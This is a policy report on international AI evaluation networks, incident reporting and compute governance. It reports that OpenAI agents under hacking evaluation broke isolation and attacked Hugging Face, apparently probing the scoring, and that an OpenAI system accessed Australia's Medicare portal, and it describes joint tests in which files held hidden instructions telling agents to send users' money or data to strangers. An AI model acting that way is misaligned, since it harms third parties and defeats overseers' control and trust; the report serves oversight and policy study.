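The Network grew out of international summits on AI. Britain hosted the first in November 2023, and governments then set up nearly a dozen agencies to work on the safety of advanced models, according to MLex's *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name*. China attended the British summit but never joined the Network. At the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the European Union agreed to connect their work. The Network first met in San Francisco that November, and its members planned their next steps around later summits in France and India.

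The ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. They began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, they dropped "safety" from the name and made Britain the coordinator, according to MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025). The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* says the change reflects long-term priorities and the pace of AI development.

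That explanation is vague, and members had been making similar changes at home. Britain's institute replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name in February 2025. In May 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI, dropped "Safety" from the name of its AI consortium and gave the group tasks including the promotion of American AI, according to ANSI's *NIST Expands and Renames Its AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026). The Network's new name probably made it easier for the United States to remain a member.

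Members decide which problems to study and which methods to recommend, but not whether a developer may release a model. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out eight points of agreement that members published in February 2026. They agreed, for example, that evaluators should state in advance what they are testing, publish enough detail for others to repeat the work, and consider different languages. They could not agree on how flexible a template for test reports should be, and they left open which findings evaluators should keep secret.

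### The pilot of 2024

The first joint test was a trial run in October and November 2024. The American, British and Singaporean institutes all gave Meta's Llama 3.1 405B the same school maths problems. Their engineers met every week, yet Singapore's first score was 89.9%, against 94.8% for Britain and 96.4% for the United States (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). The teams exchanged code, read the model's answers together, and found that they had set different limits on answer length and extracted the final number differently. After they fixed this, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

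The institutes also tried a reading test in which some questions had no answer, to see whether the model would make one up. The American team scored 82.7 out of 100, Singapore's 77.5 and Britain's 73.3. The American team had told the model to reason step by step and had spent more time improving the instructions, and this time the gap wasn't due to a mistake. A low score may therefore mean only that the testers put little effort into getting the model to perform well.

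The institutes acknowledged that both tests were probably too easy for the model. But they wanted to learn how to work together, and the maths problems were useful for that. Without the shared logs, Singapore's error could have looked like a real finding about the model.

### Ten languages, then agents

In February 2025 the institutes tested whether a model's safeguards work in languages other than English. They translated more than 6,000 prompts into nine other languages, including Swahili, Telugu and Cantonese. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and jailbreaks (tricks for getting round safeguards). Singapore then ran the prompts on Mistral Large and Gemma 2, two open-weight models (ones that anybody can download). Native speakers at the institutes and a third AI model judged the replies.

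In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), native speakers found 85.1% of one model's replies acceptable on average and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, and weakest against jailbreaks. But on privacy, the models did worse in English than in other languages. In Swahili, the gap between the two models reached 31 percentage points in some categories.

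The AI judge was less reliable than the native speakers. It disagreed with them on 18.9% of the Japanese replies and 15% of the Telugu ones. In one case, a user asked about running a DNA test on a lock of hair they had from a named man. The model gave practical advice and some warnings. The AI judge accepted the reply because of the warnings, while the human reviewer rejected it because the advice would help the user run the test.

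People had difficulties too, because a reply that broke the law in one country could be legal in another. The Canadian team translated its prompts into Hong Kong Cantonese but judged the replies by Canadian law. One prompt was meant to get the model to violate the copyright on T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which had expired in Canada in 2016.

The third test, in July 2025, covered AI agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes 156 tasks on fraud and leaks of private information, which the institutes ran in nine languages. The agents had simulated tools, such as a file reader or a payment system. Some tasks were openly criminal. In others, the user made a harmless request, but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send the user's money or data to a stranger. The agent passed these tasks if it did the job and ignored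 the instruction.

The larger agent passed about 46% of the tasks on average and the smaller one about 23%. Not all of the failures were dangerous, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless request or, on some tasks, if it couldn't work the tools. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks.

The pass rate in English was about 40%, slightly above the overall average. That figure comes from 312 results (156 tasks for each of two agents), so its margin of error is roughly five points either way, and the difference could easily be noise.

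Two AI judges also graded the agents and disagreed with human reviewers on 15% to 41% of the tasks, depending on the judge and the language. One judge noted that an agent had started a harmful task but still graded it as an outright refusal. Reviewers from the institutes also differed with one another. Some insisted on choosing pass or fail, while others more readily marked a case as impossible to assess. The institutes also debated whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name.

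Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran a separate set of hacking exercises on two open-source models. They changed one setting at a time to see what affected the score. The choice of exercises mattered most, while rewording the instructions or removing a tool made no significant difference. One model used up its text allowance in about 81% of its failures on the harder set, but doubling the allowance barely helped. On the easier set, the other model solved 45 of the 79 exercises on some attempts but not others. An institute that tried each exercise only once could therefore have reported a misleading score.

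| Test | Models | Material | Institutes that ran models | Main lesson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | Maths, reading, and general knowledge in 14 languages | US, UK, Singapore | Small differences in method change scores |
| February 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2, plus cybersecurity tests | Five kinds of harm in ten languages | Singapore, Japan, Australia; UK for cybersecurity | AI judges miss harmful advice that comes with a warning |
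| July 2025 | Unnamed models, some closed and some open | Fraud and leaks in nine languages; 119 hacking exercises | Singapore, France, South Korea; UK, EU and Australia for hacking | Agents are harder to grade than chatbots |

Developers have replaced the tested models several times over, so the scores are not a sound basis for judging a system on sale in December 2026. The lessons about method have lasted better. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) looked for every joint test that the Network had published by October 2026 and found only these three. The members have since focused on guidance.

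### The guidance of July 2026

The Network completed its first guidance around the time of a meeting in Seoul in July 2026. It is for outside evaluators, who test models that somebody else has built. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), whose author is the Network under its new initials, takes them through a test in order:

1. Decide what the test is for and define exactly what it should measure.
2. Choose an existing set of questions. Check that it isn't too easy and that the model is unlikely to have seen the answers in training.
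3. Write down the instructions, the settings and the method of scoring.
4. Improve the instructions on one part of the questions and report the score on another part.
5. Start with a small run to catch errors, then do the full run and keep complete logs.
6. Read the model's answers for bugs, cheating and signs that it has recognised the test.

The fourth step matters because evaluators who adjust their instructions until the model does well on one set of questions will overestimate how well it does on new ones. NAAIMES suggests using a few questions for exploration, 70% to 80% for tuning and 20% to 30% for the final score. With 200 questions, this leaves about 50 for the final score, where a result of 80% has a margin of error of about 11 points either way. The members call the percentages a rule of thumb, and a small institute may well have to write more questions before it can follow them.

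The guidance also addresses both disagreements from the pilot. Evaluators should always score answers in the same way, which would have prevented the confusion over the maths problems. They may vary their instructions to the model when trying to find its best performance, as the American team did in the reading test, but they should record every change so that others can see how much effort they made to improve the result.

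The guidance offers little on agents. NAAIMES says many of its practices apply to them, but leaves problems specific to agents to other publications, such as those by NIST and METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models. These problems include building a closed environment that an agent can't escape and measuring whether it behaves reliably over a long task. AISI says members will turn to agents next. The guidance also excludes attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of how likely a model is to misbehave, and tests of how much it helps a person do something dangerous.

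The guidance doesn't cover how to interpret results either. The British and Japanese institutes could follow every step, get the same score and still disagree about whether the model is dangerous.

Some members have published their own views on the remaining questions. France's institute recommends starting with the decision a test should inform and doing quick checks before expensive ones. Canada's institute favours publishing as much as possible, except details that would help someone build a weapon or get round a safeguard. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?* treats good reporting as a condition of meaningful oversight.

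The guidance is at step 2 of the decision scale. It could gain force if governments wrote it into their own rules, as bank supervisors do with the Basel standards. One possible place is the EU's code of practice for developers of general-purpose models, which, as NAAIMES notes, already requires reproducible evaluations whose results hold outside the test.

### Who controls a joint test

A joint test needs a model, a common protocol, a secure place to run it and an agreement on what to publish, and different people control each of these.

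| Requirement | Who controls it | What the Network did |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | The developer, unless anyone can download the model; governments can also restrict access | Mostly used models that anyone can download |
| Common protocol | The institutes that lead the test | Singapore and Britain wrote most of the methods |
| Running the model | Whoever has the computers and software | Canada and Kenya have no recorded runs |
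| Secure handling | Each institute and its government | Relied mainly on public test questions and simulated tools |
| Publication | The institutes; for an unreleased model, probably the developer too | Published methods and scores but hid which model got which score in the later tests |

Adan and colleagues, who work mainly at Oxford, the University of the Witwatersrand and the Centre for AI Security and Access, went through the records of all three tests to see who did what. Singapore and Britain led part of every test and ran models in each. Kenya's role grew between the two tests in 2025. In the first, it judged replies in Swahili, and in the second, it wrote ten tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for the agents. But Singapore ran and scored those tasks using its own software and scoring method.

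Adan and colleagues conclude that a country can contribute to an evaluation without having real authority over it. The criticism is fair, but their evidence has limits. Canada is rich and, like Kenya, has no recorded runs, so a lack of money can't be the whole explanation. The records don't show whether either country wanted to run the models. A small institute might reasonably prefer to spend its staff time on the language that only its people can judge.

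However, the division of work had a drawback. In the test of agents, the AI judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili. India isn't a member, and Kenya had no control over the judges. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant have direct access to the model and lead at least one part of the test. For Kenya, this could mean choosing the harms that matter most there and running the Swahili tests itself.

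The Network's decision to hide which model got which score also made the results less useful. A Kenyan bank choosing between Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in 2025 could learn that one of them had much weaker safeguards in Swahili, but not which one.

### Access before release

None of the three tests depended on a developer handing over an unreleased model. A government that wants to find a dangerous ability before the public can use it has to negotiate with the developer. Britain's institute, UK AISI, reports that it had conducted several pre-release tests within its first year or so and had begun joint testing with its American counterpart under a memorandum. Two governments that trust each other can therefore make more progress on joint testing than a group of ten.

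CAISI has agreements with five American developers. The June 2026 order provides for the US government to get up to 30 days of early access, but it does not directly mention testing, and Tanner and colleagues find it unclear whether that access will connect to CAISI's evaluations or run separately. The order rules out any mandatory licence. Because the access is for the US government, a foreign institute would need its own arrangement with the developer.

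The American government can interfere with such arrangements. In the same month, it temporarily suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's models. Cameron Kerry of the Brookings Institution, one of Tanner's co-authors, called this an embargo and thought it damaged American hopes of exporting AI. It is unclear whether the suspension affected foreign AI institutes, since some, such as Britain's, might have kept their access under separate agreements. But every institute abroad now has to allow for the American government cutting off a model halfway through a test.

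Even with access to a released model, an evaluator who can only send questions and read answers cannot examine the model's internal workings, which many rigorous tests require. Adan and colleagues point out that outside researchers who probe a model's weaknesses also risk losing their accounts or facing legal threats. Open-weight models avoid these problems, which is a good reason for the Network to have used them.

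### How far agreement on method goes

Technical bodies arguably succeed where diplomats fail because they only have to agree on method. When the three institutes got different maths scores, they could look at the logs and find out why, without any government having to give anything up. The APEC delegates who argued over "AI" and "SI" had no similar record to help them settle their dispute. The Network has also survived a change of American president. Although President Trump opposes global regulation of AI, the United States remains a member, and NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* presented the agreed practices to an American audience.

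But the members have agreed partly because they have kept to subjects that are easy to agree on. Their guidance helps evaluators measure a dangerous ability, such as hacking, but it doesn't cover attempts to break a model's safeguards or how to interpret the results. A finding in either area could embarrass a developer or its government. Underdal's law of the least ambitious program would predict these omissions. Measurement methods can also contain political choices, since someone has to decide what counts as harm before measuring it.

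The most serious objection to joint testing is that no network member has promised to delay a model, restrict its use or even question its developer because of the results. Members could reply, correctly, that a shared method helps each government make its own decisions. That reply would be more convincing if they had published a case of a government using a joint result this way.

The Network also depends on governments that can withdraw money or staff. The United States helped lead the pilot joint test, contributed only comments to the second and took no part in the third, although the British-led team used hacking exercises that CAISI had adapted. If Singapore or Britain lost interest too, joint testing would probably stop, because no other institute has led more than one test.

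China's absence also limits the Network. Member institutes can test many Chinese models without Beijing's permission because anyone can download them, but they need Chinese cooperation to test a model before release or to have Chinese developers adopt their methods.

### Links with China and the United Nations

China has begun to promote its own arrangement. At a UN-backed AI summit in Geneva in July 2026, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, launched an International Initiative on Co-building Foundation Model Evaluation Ecosystems. According to Tanner and colleagues, the institute invited organisations around the world to pool their testing capacity and questions. So far the initiative is an invitation, which puts it at step 1 of the scale. If it grows into a working group with different methods, a developer could choose whichever group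 gives it better marks.

Singapore has shown that Chinese experts can take part in practical work. It organised a regional challenge in which people tried to bypass the safeguards of advanced models in Asian languages. *Strengthening global AI Safety*, an article by officials from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, reports that the participants came from ASEAN countries, China, India, Japan and South Korea. The challenge took place outside the Network, so no member had to agree to admit China.

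The institutes could also link their work with that of the UN scientific panel on AI. Rebecca Finlay, head of the non-profit Partnership on AI, proposed this in July 2026. In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, Finlay (2026) argues that it would give more of the world a say in what evaluators measure and how. She was co-leading a session at the UN's Geneva dialogue, but the proposal was her own, not an official offer. As a modest start, the panel could name harms that matter in countries without an institute, and the Network could work out how to test for them.

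The Network could do more even without new members or early access. It could, for instance, agree to test every major model within 30 days of its release. Kenya, Japan and Singapore would check safeguards in their languages, Britain and the EU would run the hacking exercises, and the coordinator would publish each named model's scores by day 45. This would be a standing procedure with assigned duties and deadlines, which is step 4 on the scale. It would cover Chinese models as well as American ones. The results would come too late to stop a release, but a hospital considering whether to give the model access to its patient records could wait six weeks for them.

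## Can voluntary forums share AI incidents in time?

The OECD and the G7 have both worked on AI incidents since 2023, but neither has set a deadline for reporting one. A hospital can wait six weeks for the scores of a model it might buy, but it needs to know sooner than that if an agent it already uses has copied patient files at another hospital.

### Seven choices in a reporting system

Anyone who sets up a reporting system has to settle seven things:

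1. Definition: which events count, and whether near misses are among them.
2. Threshold: how serious an event must be before anyone has to report it.
3. Reporter: the developer, the business that uses the model, the victim or any member of the public.
4. Recipient: a regulator, an AI institute, other governments or everyone.
5. Deadline: when the first report is due and what starts the clock.
6. Confidentiality: who may see the report and what they may do with it.
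7. Follow-up: who investigates, warns others and checks that the fault is gone.

Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, divide the subject a little differently, starting with the policy goal. That goal determines much of the rest of a reporting system's design. A government that wants to know which kinds of AI fail most often can collect reports from anyone, once a year. But to stop an AI agent that has got into one hospital from getting into another, it needs the name of the AI system within hours, from someone who can read the logs.

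The reporting threshold is especially important for agents because they carry out so many tasks. Suppose a developer's agents carry out ten million tasks a day and exceed their permissions in one out of every 10,000. An office that received a report on each of those 1,000 daily events would probably miss the one that mattered. If the developer had to report only events that involved somebody else's computer system, and one in 1,000 did, the office would get one report a day.

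### The OECD's definitions and form

Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) set out the OECD's definitions in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*. An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly injures people, disrupts critical infrastructure, violates rights, or damages property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to any of these harms.

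Near misses therefore count as hazards. An agent that opens a folder without permission is harder to classify, because the answer depends on what the folder holds. Opening medical records may break a privacy law, which would make the event an incident, while opening lunch menus is a hazard at most. The person reporting the event has to choose among five levels of severity (hazard, serious hazard, incident, serious incident and disaster), and two honest people could choose differently.

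The form has 29 fields, of which seven are mandatory: a title, a description, the AI system's role in the event, details of the person reporting, supporting material, severity, and type of harm. The date, the country, and the names of the system and its developer are optional, so someone could file a complete report without saying which system failed or when.

The system's name is optional because anyone may file a report, including a patient who doesn't know which model is behind a clinic's chatbot, and because the OECD lets national authorities make more fields mandatory. This suits a research database, but a report that doesn't name the system is nearly worthless as a warning.

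The reporting form sets no deadline, and no office is required to act on it. In 2025 the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor took its cases from reputable news outlets, so it couldn't warn governments about an incident before the press reported it. The OECD planned to let people submit cases themselves.

The Global Partnership on AI, a group of governments that works through the OECD, approved the framework by written procedure in December 2024. The framework is common guidance, step 2 of the decision scale. The OECD already runs something more practical for ordinary goods, a portal of product recalls from 47 jurisdictions. But a recall appears there only after an authority has decided on it and published it. Governments find it much easier to share a published recall than an unexplained failure at one of their leading companies.

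### What companies report under the Hiroshima process

The G7's work began under Japan's presidency in 2023 with the Hiroshima AI Process and its voluntary code of conduct for developers. Since February 2025, companies have been able to file reports on how they follow the code. According to Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026), OECD secretary-general Mathias Cormann said in New Delhi in February 2026 that 25 organisations in nine countries had filed reports.

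The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* is a questionnaire about companies' practices. Companies state whether they have a way to receive or share incident reports, with whom, and whether the channel is always open or used only when relevant. They also describe how they keep records of incidents and may add when they would tell senior managers or outsiders. They can answer "no" to the question about sharing, and they are not required to list the incidents they have had.

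The OECD launched this version in Paris on 28 May 2026. According to OECD (2026), more than 50 organisations had pledged to use it, including Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, a preparatory school and the Paris transport operator. Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI were not on the launch list, though any could file later. The OECD invites companies to update their reports once a year.

A yearly account of procedures is still somewhat useful because it can show which companies lack a channel for incident reports, which isn't obvious from outside. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) compared developers and found no framework for reporting serious incidents at Google DeepMind, only a promise that Google would "aim to share" information with the authorities if a model posed a serious, unmitigated risk. Companies that answer the OECD's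 questions in public are at least easier to compare. This is step 3, joint activity by volunteers, but the activity is describing procedures.

Cormann called coordinated transparency and incident reporting the most critical piece of safety infrastructure for frontier AI and said the next stage was to share failures and near misses. He thought the OECD's common framework could eventually become an international response centre that passed alerts between governments and developers. Miailhe, who opened that event, made a similar case to APEC's researchers three months later.

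### What the G7 leaders agreed at Évian

The G7 leaders met at Évian, France, from 15 to 17 June 2026. In preparation, their digital ministers had commended the revised Hiroshima framework on 29 May as a "key multi-stakeholder platform" (G7, 2026). The ministers also planned talks with members of the Network on how to compare risk assessments, but made no commitment on incidents. Tanner and colleagues report that incident sharing came up in the discussions at Évian, but the leaders' texts didn't mention the Hiroshima process.

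The G7 leaders made one request that bears on incidents. In their *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026), they asked the G7 cyber expert group to "enhance information sharing and identify best practices" in light of recent frontier models. They qualified the request with "as appropriate" and also encouraged more dialogue between cybersecurity agencies. The expert group deals with cyber risks to the financial system, and the request appears in a paragraph mainly about finance. A central bank might therefore learn through the group about a model that finds vulnerabilities in payment software, but a health ministry would need another source.

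The leaders named a body and a task, but not what the group should share or by when, so the request remains close to step 1. *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) also quotes a commitment to share data, impartial evaluations and common standards for assessing AI models. Those words don't appear in the growth statement, and they concern testing more than incidents.

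The other leaders had just seen how little warning they could expect. When the American government suspended access to Anthropic's models on 12 June, the company shut down two of them worldwide without advance notice, according to Bitter. The United States will host the G7 in 2027, so any successor to the Évian request will depend on Washington's interest.

### Two events in the summer of 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents being evaluated for their hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose website developers use to share models and data. In an August 2026 report, METR counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged messages even though they were supposed to be isolated from one another, and found that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation's scoring worked.

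In the second event, one of OpenAI's systems gained access to a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. This happened on 18 June, the day after the Évian summit ended, and OpenAI reported it to the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days later.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 17 June | G7 leaders ask for better information sharing on frontier AI |
| 18 June | Access to the Medicare portal |
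| 11–13 July | Attack on Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible |
| 23 July | APEC's digital ministers meet in Chengdu |
| 26 August | OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research publish reports on the attack |
| 10 September | OpenAI tells the Australian government about the Medicare portal |

News of the Hugging Face intrusion spread fairly fast because the victim was a software company that noticed it and disclosed it within three days of its end. By 23 July, participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues convened were citing OpenAI's part in it. No international forum appears to have passed on the warning. APEC's digital ministers, who met in Chengdu that day, named no office that could have received a report.

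Between 16 and 20 July, the public knew that Hugging Face had been attacked but not that AI agents from a leading developer had probably done it. Hugging Face could see what the intruders did on its own computers, but only OpenAI had records of the agents' activity on its side. A useful forum would therefore pass reports both ways between victims and developers. On 16 July, it could have asked every frontier developer to check whether its own agents were involved, and OpenAI might have looked sooner.

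The developers' own industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, was the most likely body to share incidents in time. It runs secure channels for companies to exchange information about weaknesses in their models, threats to those models, and dangerous capabilities. An attack by a member's model on an outside company doesn't clearly fit any of these categories, and the group takes no part in mandatory incident reporting.

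The Medicare case is more worrying because a foreign government relied on an American developer to tell it what had happened. No forum seems to have played a part, although Australia belongs to the OECD, APEC and the Network. OpenAI had pledged in May to file a Hiroshima report, but that pledge did not require it to report individual incidents.

The 84 days run from the access to the report, but a developer can only report what it has noticed. If OpenAI found the access in early September, it reported quickly and the fault lay in its monitoring. If it knew in June, it withheld something that Australian officials needed. A reporting deadline that runs from discovery would help in the second case. In the first, it would help only if developers also had to check their agents' records regularly.

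### Early warning of nuclear accidents

Governments have solved part of this problem before. A reactor at Chernobyl, in the Soviet Union, exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government announced the accident only after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout two days later. Governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident that September, and it came into force a month later. The United States and China are both parties.

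Under the convention, a state must "forthwith" notify other states that the accident may affect, either directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which passes the notice on. It must give the time, place and nature of the accident, then send further details as they become available. Each party must name a contact point that is available round the clock. The duty to notify also covers accidents at private facilities under a state's jurisdiction, so a government can't use private ownership as an excuse not to report.

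The convention's list of facilities leaves out nuclear weapons, for which notification is voluntary. It sets no deadline in hours. The threshold for notification is a release across borders that could matter for another country's radiological safety, and the government that had the accident is the first to judge whether that threshold has been met. Although the convention is binding, it sits at step 4 of the scale because there is no automatic penalty for failing to notify.

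A government can also keep quiet. In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium, but no state reported an accident. Scientists later traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia has a large nuclear reprocessing plant, but Russia denied responsibility. Neighbouring countries knew about the cloud only because they could measure it. They have no similar way to detect incidents involving AI agents, because the evidence of what the agents did is in the private records of developers and victims. An AI incident treaty that copied the 1986 text would therefore depend even more on honest reporting.

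### Computer emergency teams without a treaty

APCERT, the Asia Pacific Computer Emergency Response Team, is a network of teams that respond to cyberattacks. It was founded in 2003 and operates without a treaty. Its membership extends well beyond that of the ASEAN platform for similar teams and includes teams from China, Japan, India, Australia and Taiwan, so it has kept rivals working together for over twenty years. Japan's team runs the secretariat. The United States has no operational member.

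If attackers use a computer in Malaysia to steal from a Korean bank, the Korean team can call its Malaysian counterpart and ask it to get the machine taken offline. Nobody has to agree first on who is to blame. The teams keep contact points for urgent cases and mark sensitive information with coloured labels. A red label restricts information to the people in the conversation, while a green one lets them share it within their professional community.

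The teams hold a drill once a year. The organisers send out details of an imaginary attack in stages, and the teams have a few hours to analyse it, contact each other and report what they would do. The drill quickly exposes wrong telephone numbers and officials who don't know whether they are allowed to share a file. It also lets the staff get to know one another a little before a real emergency.

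APCERT's teams can decline to answer, and they can't compel companies to share information. They work well together partly because a cyberattack usually comes from an outside attacker, so the Korean bank's team isn't accusing the Malaysian government of anything. With frontier AI, a report may implicate a company that another government regards as a national asset.

| Choice | OECD form | Hiroshima reports | Nuclear convention | APCERT |
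|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | Incidents and hazards | Company practices | Accidents at listed nuclear facilities, but not with weapons | Cyberattacks and weaknesses |
| Threshold | None for filing | None | Possible effect on another country | Left to the teams |
| Reporter | Anyone | Companies that volunteer | The state responsible | Member teams |
| Recipient | The OECD or a national authority | The public, through the OECD | Affected states and the IAEA | The teams concerned |
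| Deadline | None | Yearly update invited | "Forthwith" | None in law; contacts for urgent cases |
| Confidentiality | Subject to national law | Published | States may mark information as confidential | Coloured labels |
| Follow-up | Analysis | Periodic review | Further reports and consultation | Technical help and drills |
| Decision scale | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3, close to 4 |

### What a forum could copy now

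The contact point is the easiest feature to set up. Each member would name an office that answers at any hour, and the others would test the number every few months. The Network could do this among its ten members, and Japan, South Korea and Singapore could include it in the exchange they might start in APEC. Governments could also give the job to their existing cyber teams, since both events in 2026 involved access to somebody else's computers.

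The nuclear model of a short first notice followed by updates would also work well for AI incidents. On the first day, a developer usually knows which system was involved, what the agent accessed and whether it has stopped, but rarely why it misbehaved. The developer could send those facts in a one-page notice within 24 hours and follow with an explanation after two weeks.

An AI drill might begin at 9 a.m. with a message that an agent has entered an imaginary port's booking system. Each office would have until noon to reach the developer, warn its own ports and tell the other offices what it had done. Developers would need to take part, because a drill among governments alone would skip the step that seems to have taken longest in the Medicare case.

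None of this requires developers to report incidents, but governments can require it through their own spending, without a treaty or a new law. A health ministry that buys access to a model could write into the contract that the developer must report any unauthorised contact with government systems within 24 hours of finding it. That would cover only developers that want the ministry's business, but most large developers want governments as customers.

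### Liability, secrets and rivals

Companies have good reasons not to report incidents. A report that an agent entered a government portal could become evidence in a lawsuit or a criminal case. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach in September 2026, Axios reported. That breach was already public, but a company with an incident that nobody else has noticed will see that disclosing it could lead to a similar inquiry.

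Cormann argued that developers should face no commercial or legal penalty for reporting in good faith. American aviation offers pilots similar protection. They can report mistakes to NASA, which removes their names, and the regulator normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. Accidents and crimes aren't covered. The arrangement works because the regulator can keep its promise to waive penalties. The OECD can't guarantee that a California court won't use a company's report against it, so this protection would have to come from national law.

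Trade secrets are a weaker excuse, at least for the first notice. Australia needed to know that somebody had been in the portal, not how OpenAI trains its models. Tanner and colleagues' participants suggested separating what developers disclose to the public from what they give to institutions and evaluators, and the coloured labels do roughly that. The steps to reproduce an incident, which are a field on the OECD's form, should have the strictest label because another attacker could follow them.

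Sharing incidents in a forum with wide membership risks revealing weaknesses to rivals. If the United States told all 20 other APEC members exactly how an agent had escaped its test environment, China would learn it too. The remedy is to send the details only to those who need them. The affected government would get enough to protect itself, and everyone else would get the name of the system and a recommended precaution. The incident channel that the United States and China announced in September would need a similar division between full details and basic warnings.

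Developers might also say that they need time to repair a fault before others hear of it, but that doesn't justify keeping the owner of a computer system from learning of an intrusion. Security researchers commonly give a software maker 90 days before they publish a flaw, close to the 84 days in the Medicare case, but that delay protects users from the public release of the flaw.

### What binding rules add

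Unlike the voluntary forums, California and the European Union require developers to report incidents by a deadline and can fine those that don't. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or inform an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. A large developer that fails to report can face a penalty of up to $1 million. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, which partly addresses the worry that reporting would expose secrets.

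In the EU, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The code of practice that accompanies the AI Act gives companies that sign it two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The Commission gained the power to fine these developers on 2 August 2026, after both of the summer's intrusions but before OpenAI's report to Australia.

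A legal duty to report still leaves gaps, because legislators also have to define what counts as an incident. SB 53 covers four kinds. Two of them, theft of a model and loss of control over one, count only if somebody dies or suffers bodily injury. A third requires harm from a catastrophic risk, and the fourth requires a model to deceive its own developer in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. An agent that quietly enters a health portal may fit none of these, so an 84-day delay in reporting it could be lawful in California. The OECD's definition is much broader, but nobody is obliged to report under it. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, has a 72-hour deadline, and Tanner and colleagues note that the two states have coordinated their definitions. Developers therefore don't have to classify the same event in two different ways.

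The reports also tend to stay where companies file them. California's law allows officials to pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but it doesn't list foreign governments. Without forcing any company to speak, members of a voluntary forum could agree that an authority that receives a report involving a system in another country will send that country a brief notice within a day. An official in Sacramento who read that an AI agent had entered an Australian portal would then know which office to call, and that Australia would do the same for California.

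## Can a civilian forum decide anything about computing power?

California could easily send Australia a one-page notice about an intrusion. Decisions about compute are harder, because advanced chips are scarce and the United States is trying to keep the best of them from China. They also involve three separate questions: how countries without large data centres can get access to compute, whether governments should know about very large training runs, and who may buy or rent advanced chips.

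| Question | What an operational decision might look like | What APEC's AI texts and the UN resolution contain |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Richer members give poorer ones a fixed amount of computing time from July | Investment, skills and capacity-building, with no amounts |
| Reporting | Each government tells the others within 30 days when a developer starts a run above a set size | Nothing |
| Limits | Members refuse to license advanced chips to a listed buyer | Nothing |

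APEC's leaders treat compute as something to invest in. The UN General Assembly takes a similar approach in *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the resolution that created the Global Dialogue. One of the Dialogue's topics is how to "build capacity in high-performance computing" in developing countries. Tanner and colleagues report that in the consultations before the first session, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most others put safety first. Nobody has much reason to object to this topic, because a government can support more computing power for poor countries without saying who will pay for it.

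### What a civilian scope leaves out

Under the UN resolution, the Dialogue and the scientific panel may work only in the "non-military domain", so neither can take up AI that serves a military purpose.

Negotiators added the limit to non-military AI late, in a draft of 24 June 2025, according to Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025). In that draft, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), only the resolution itself "focuses on" non-military AI. The final text, which the General Assembly adopted without a vote, also restricts what the two bodies may do afterwards. The UN handles military AI separately, through its disarmament committee, in a process that began with the Assembly's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2024).

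The clause classifies AI by purpose, while export controls classify chips by capability. The same chip could process hospital scans or help design a missile, so officials who license exports have to consider both uses. If one delegation raised chip supplies in the Dialogue as a development issue, another could reply that they were a security matter. The resolution has no test for settling that dispute and assigns nobody to settle it, so in practice a government can exclude a subject by calling it military.

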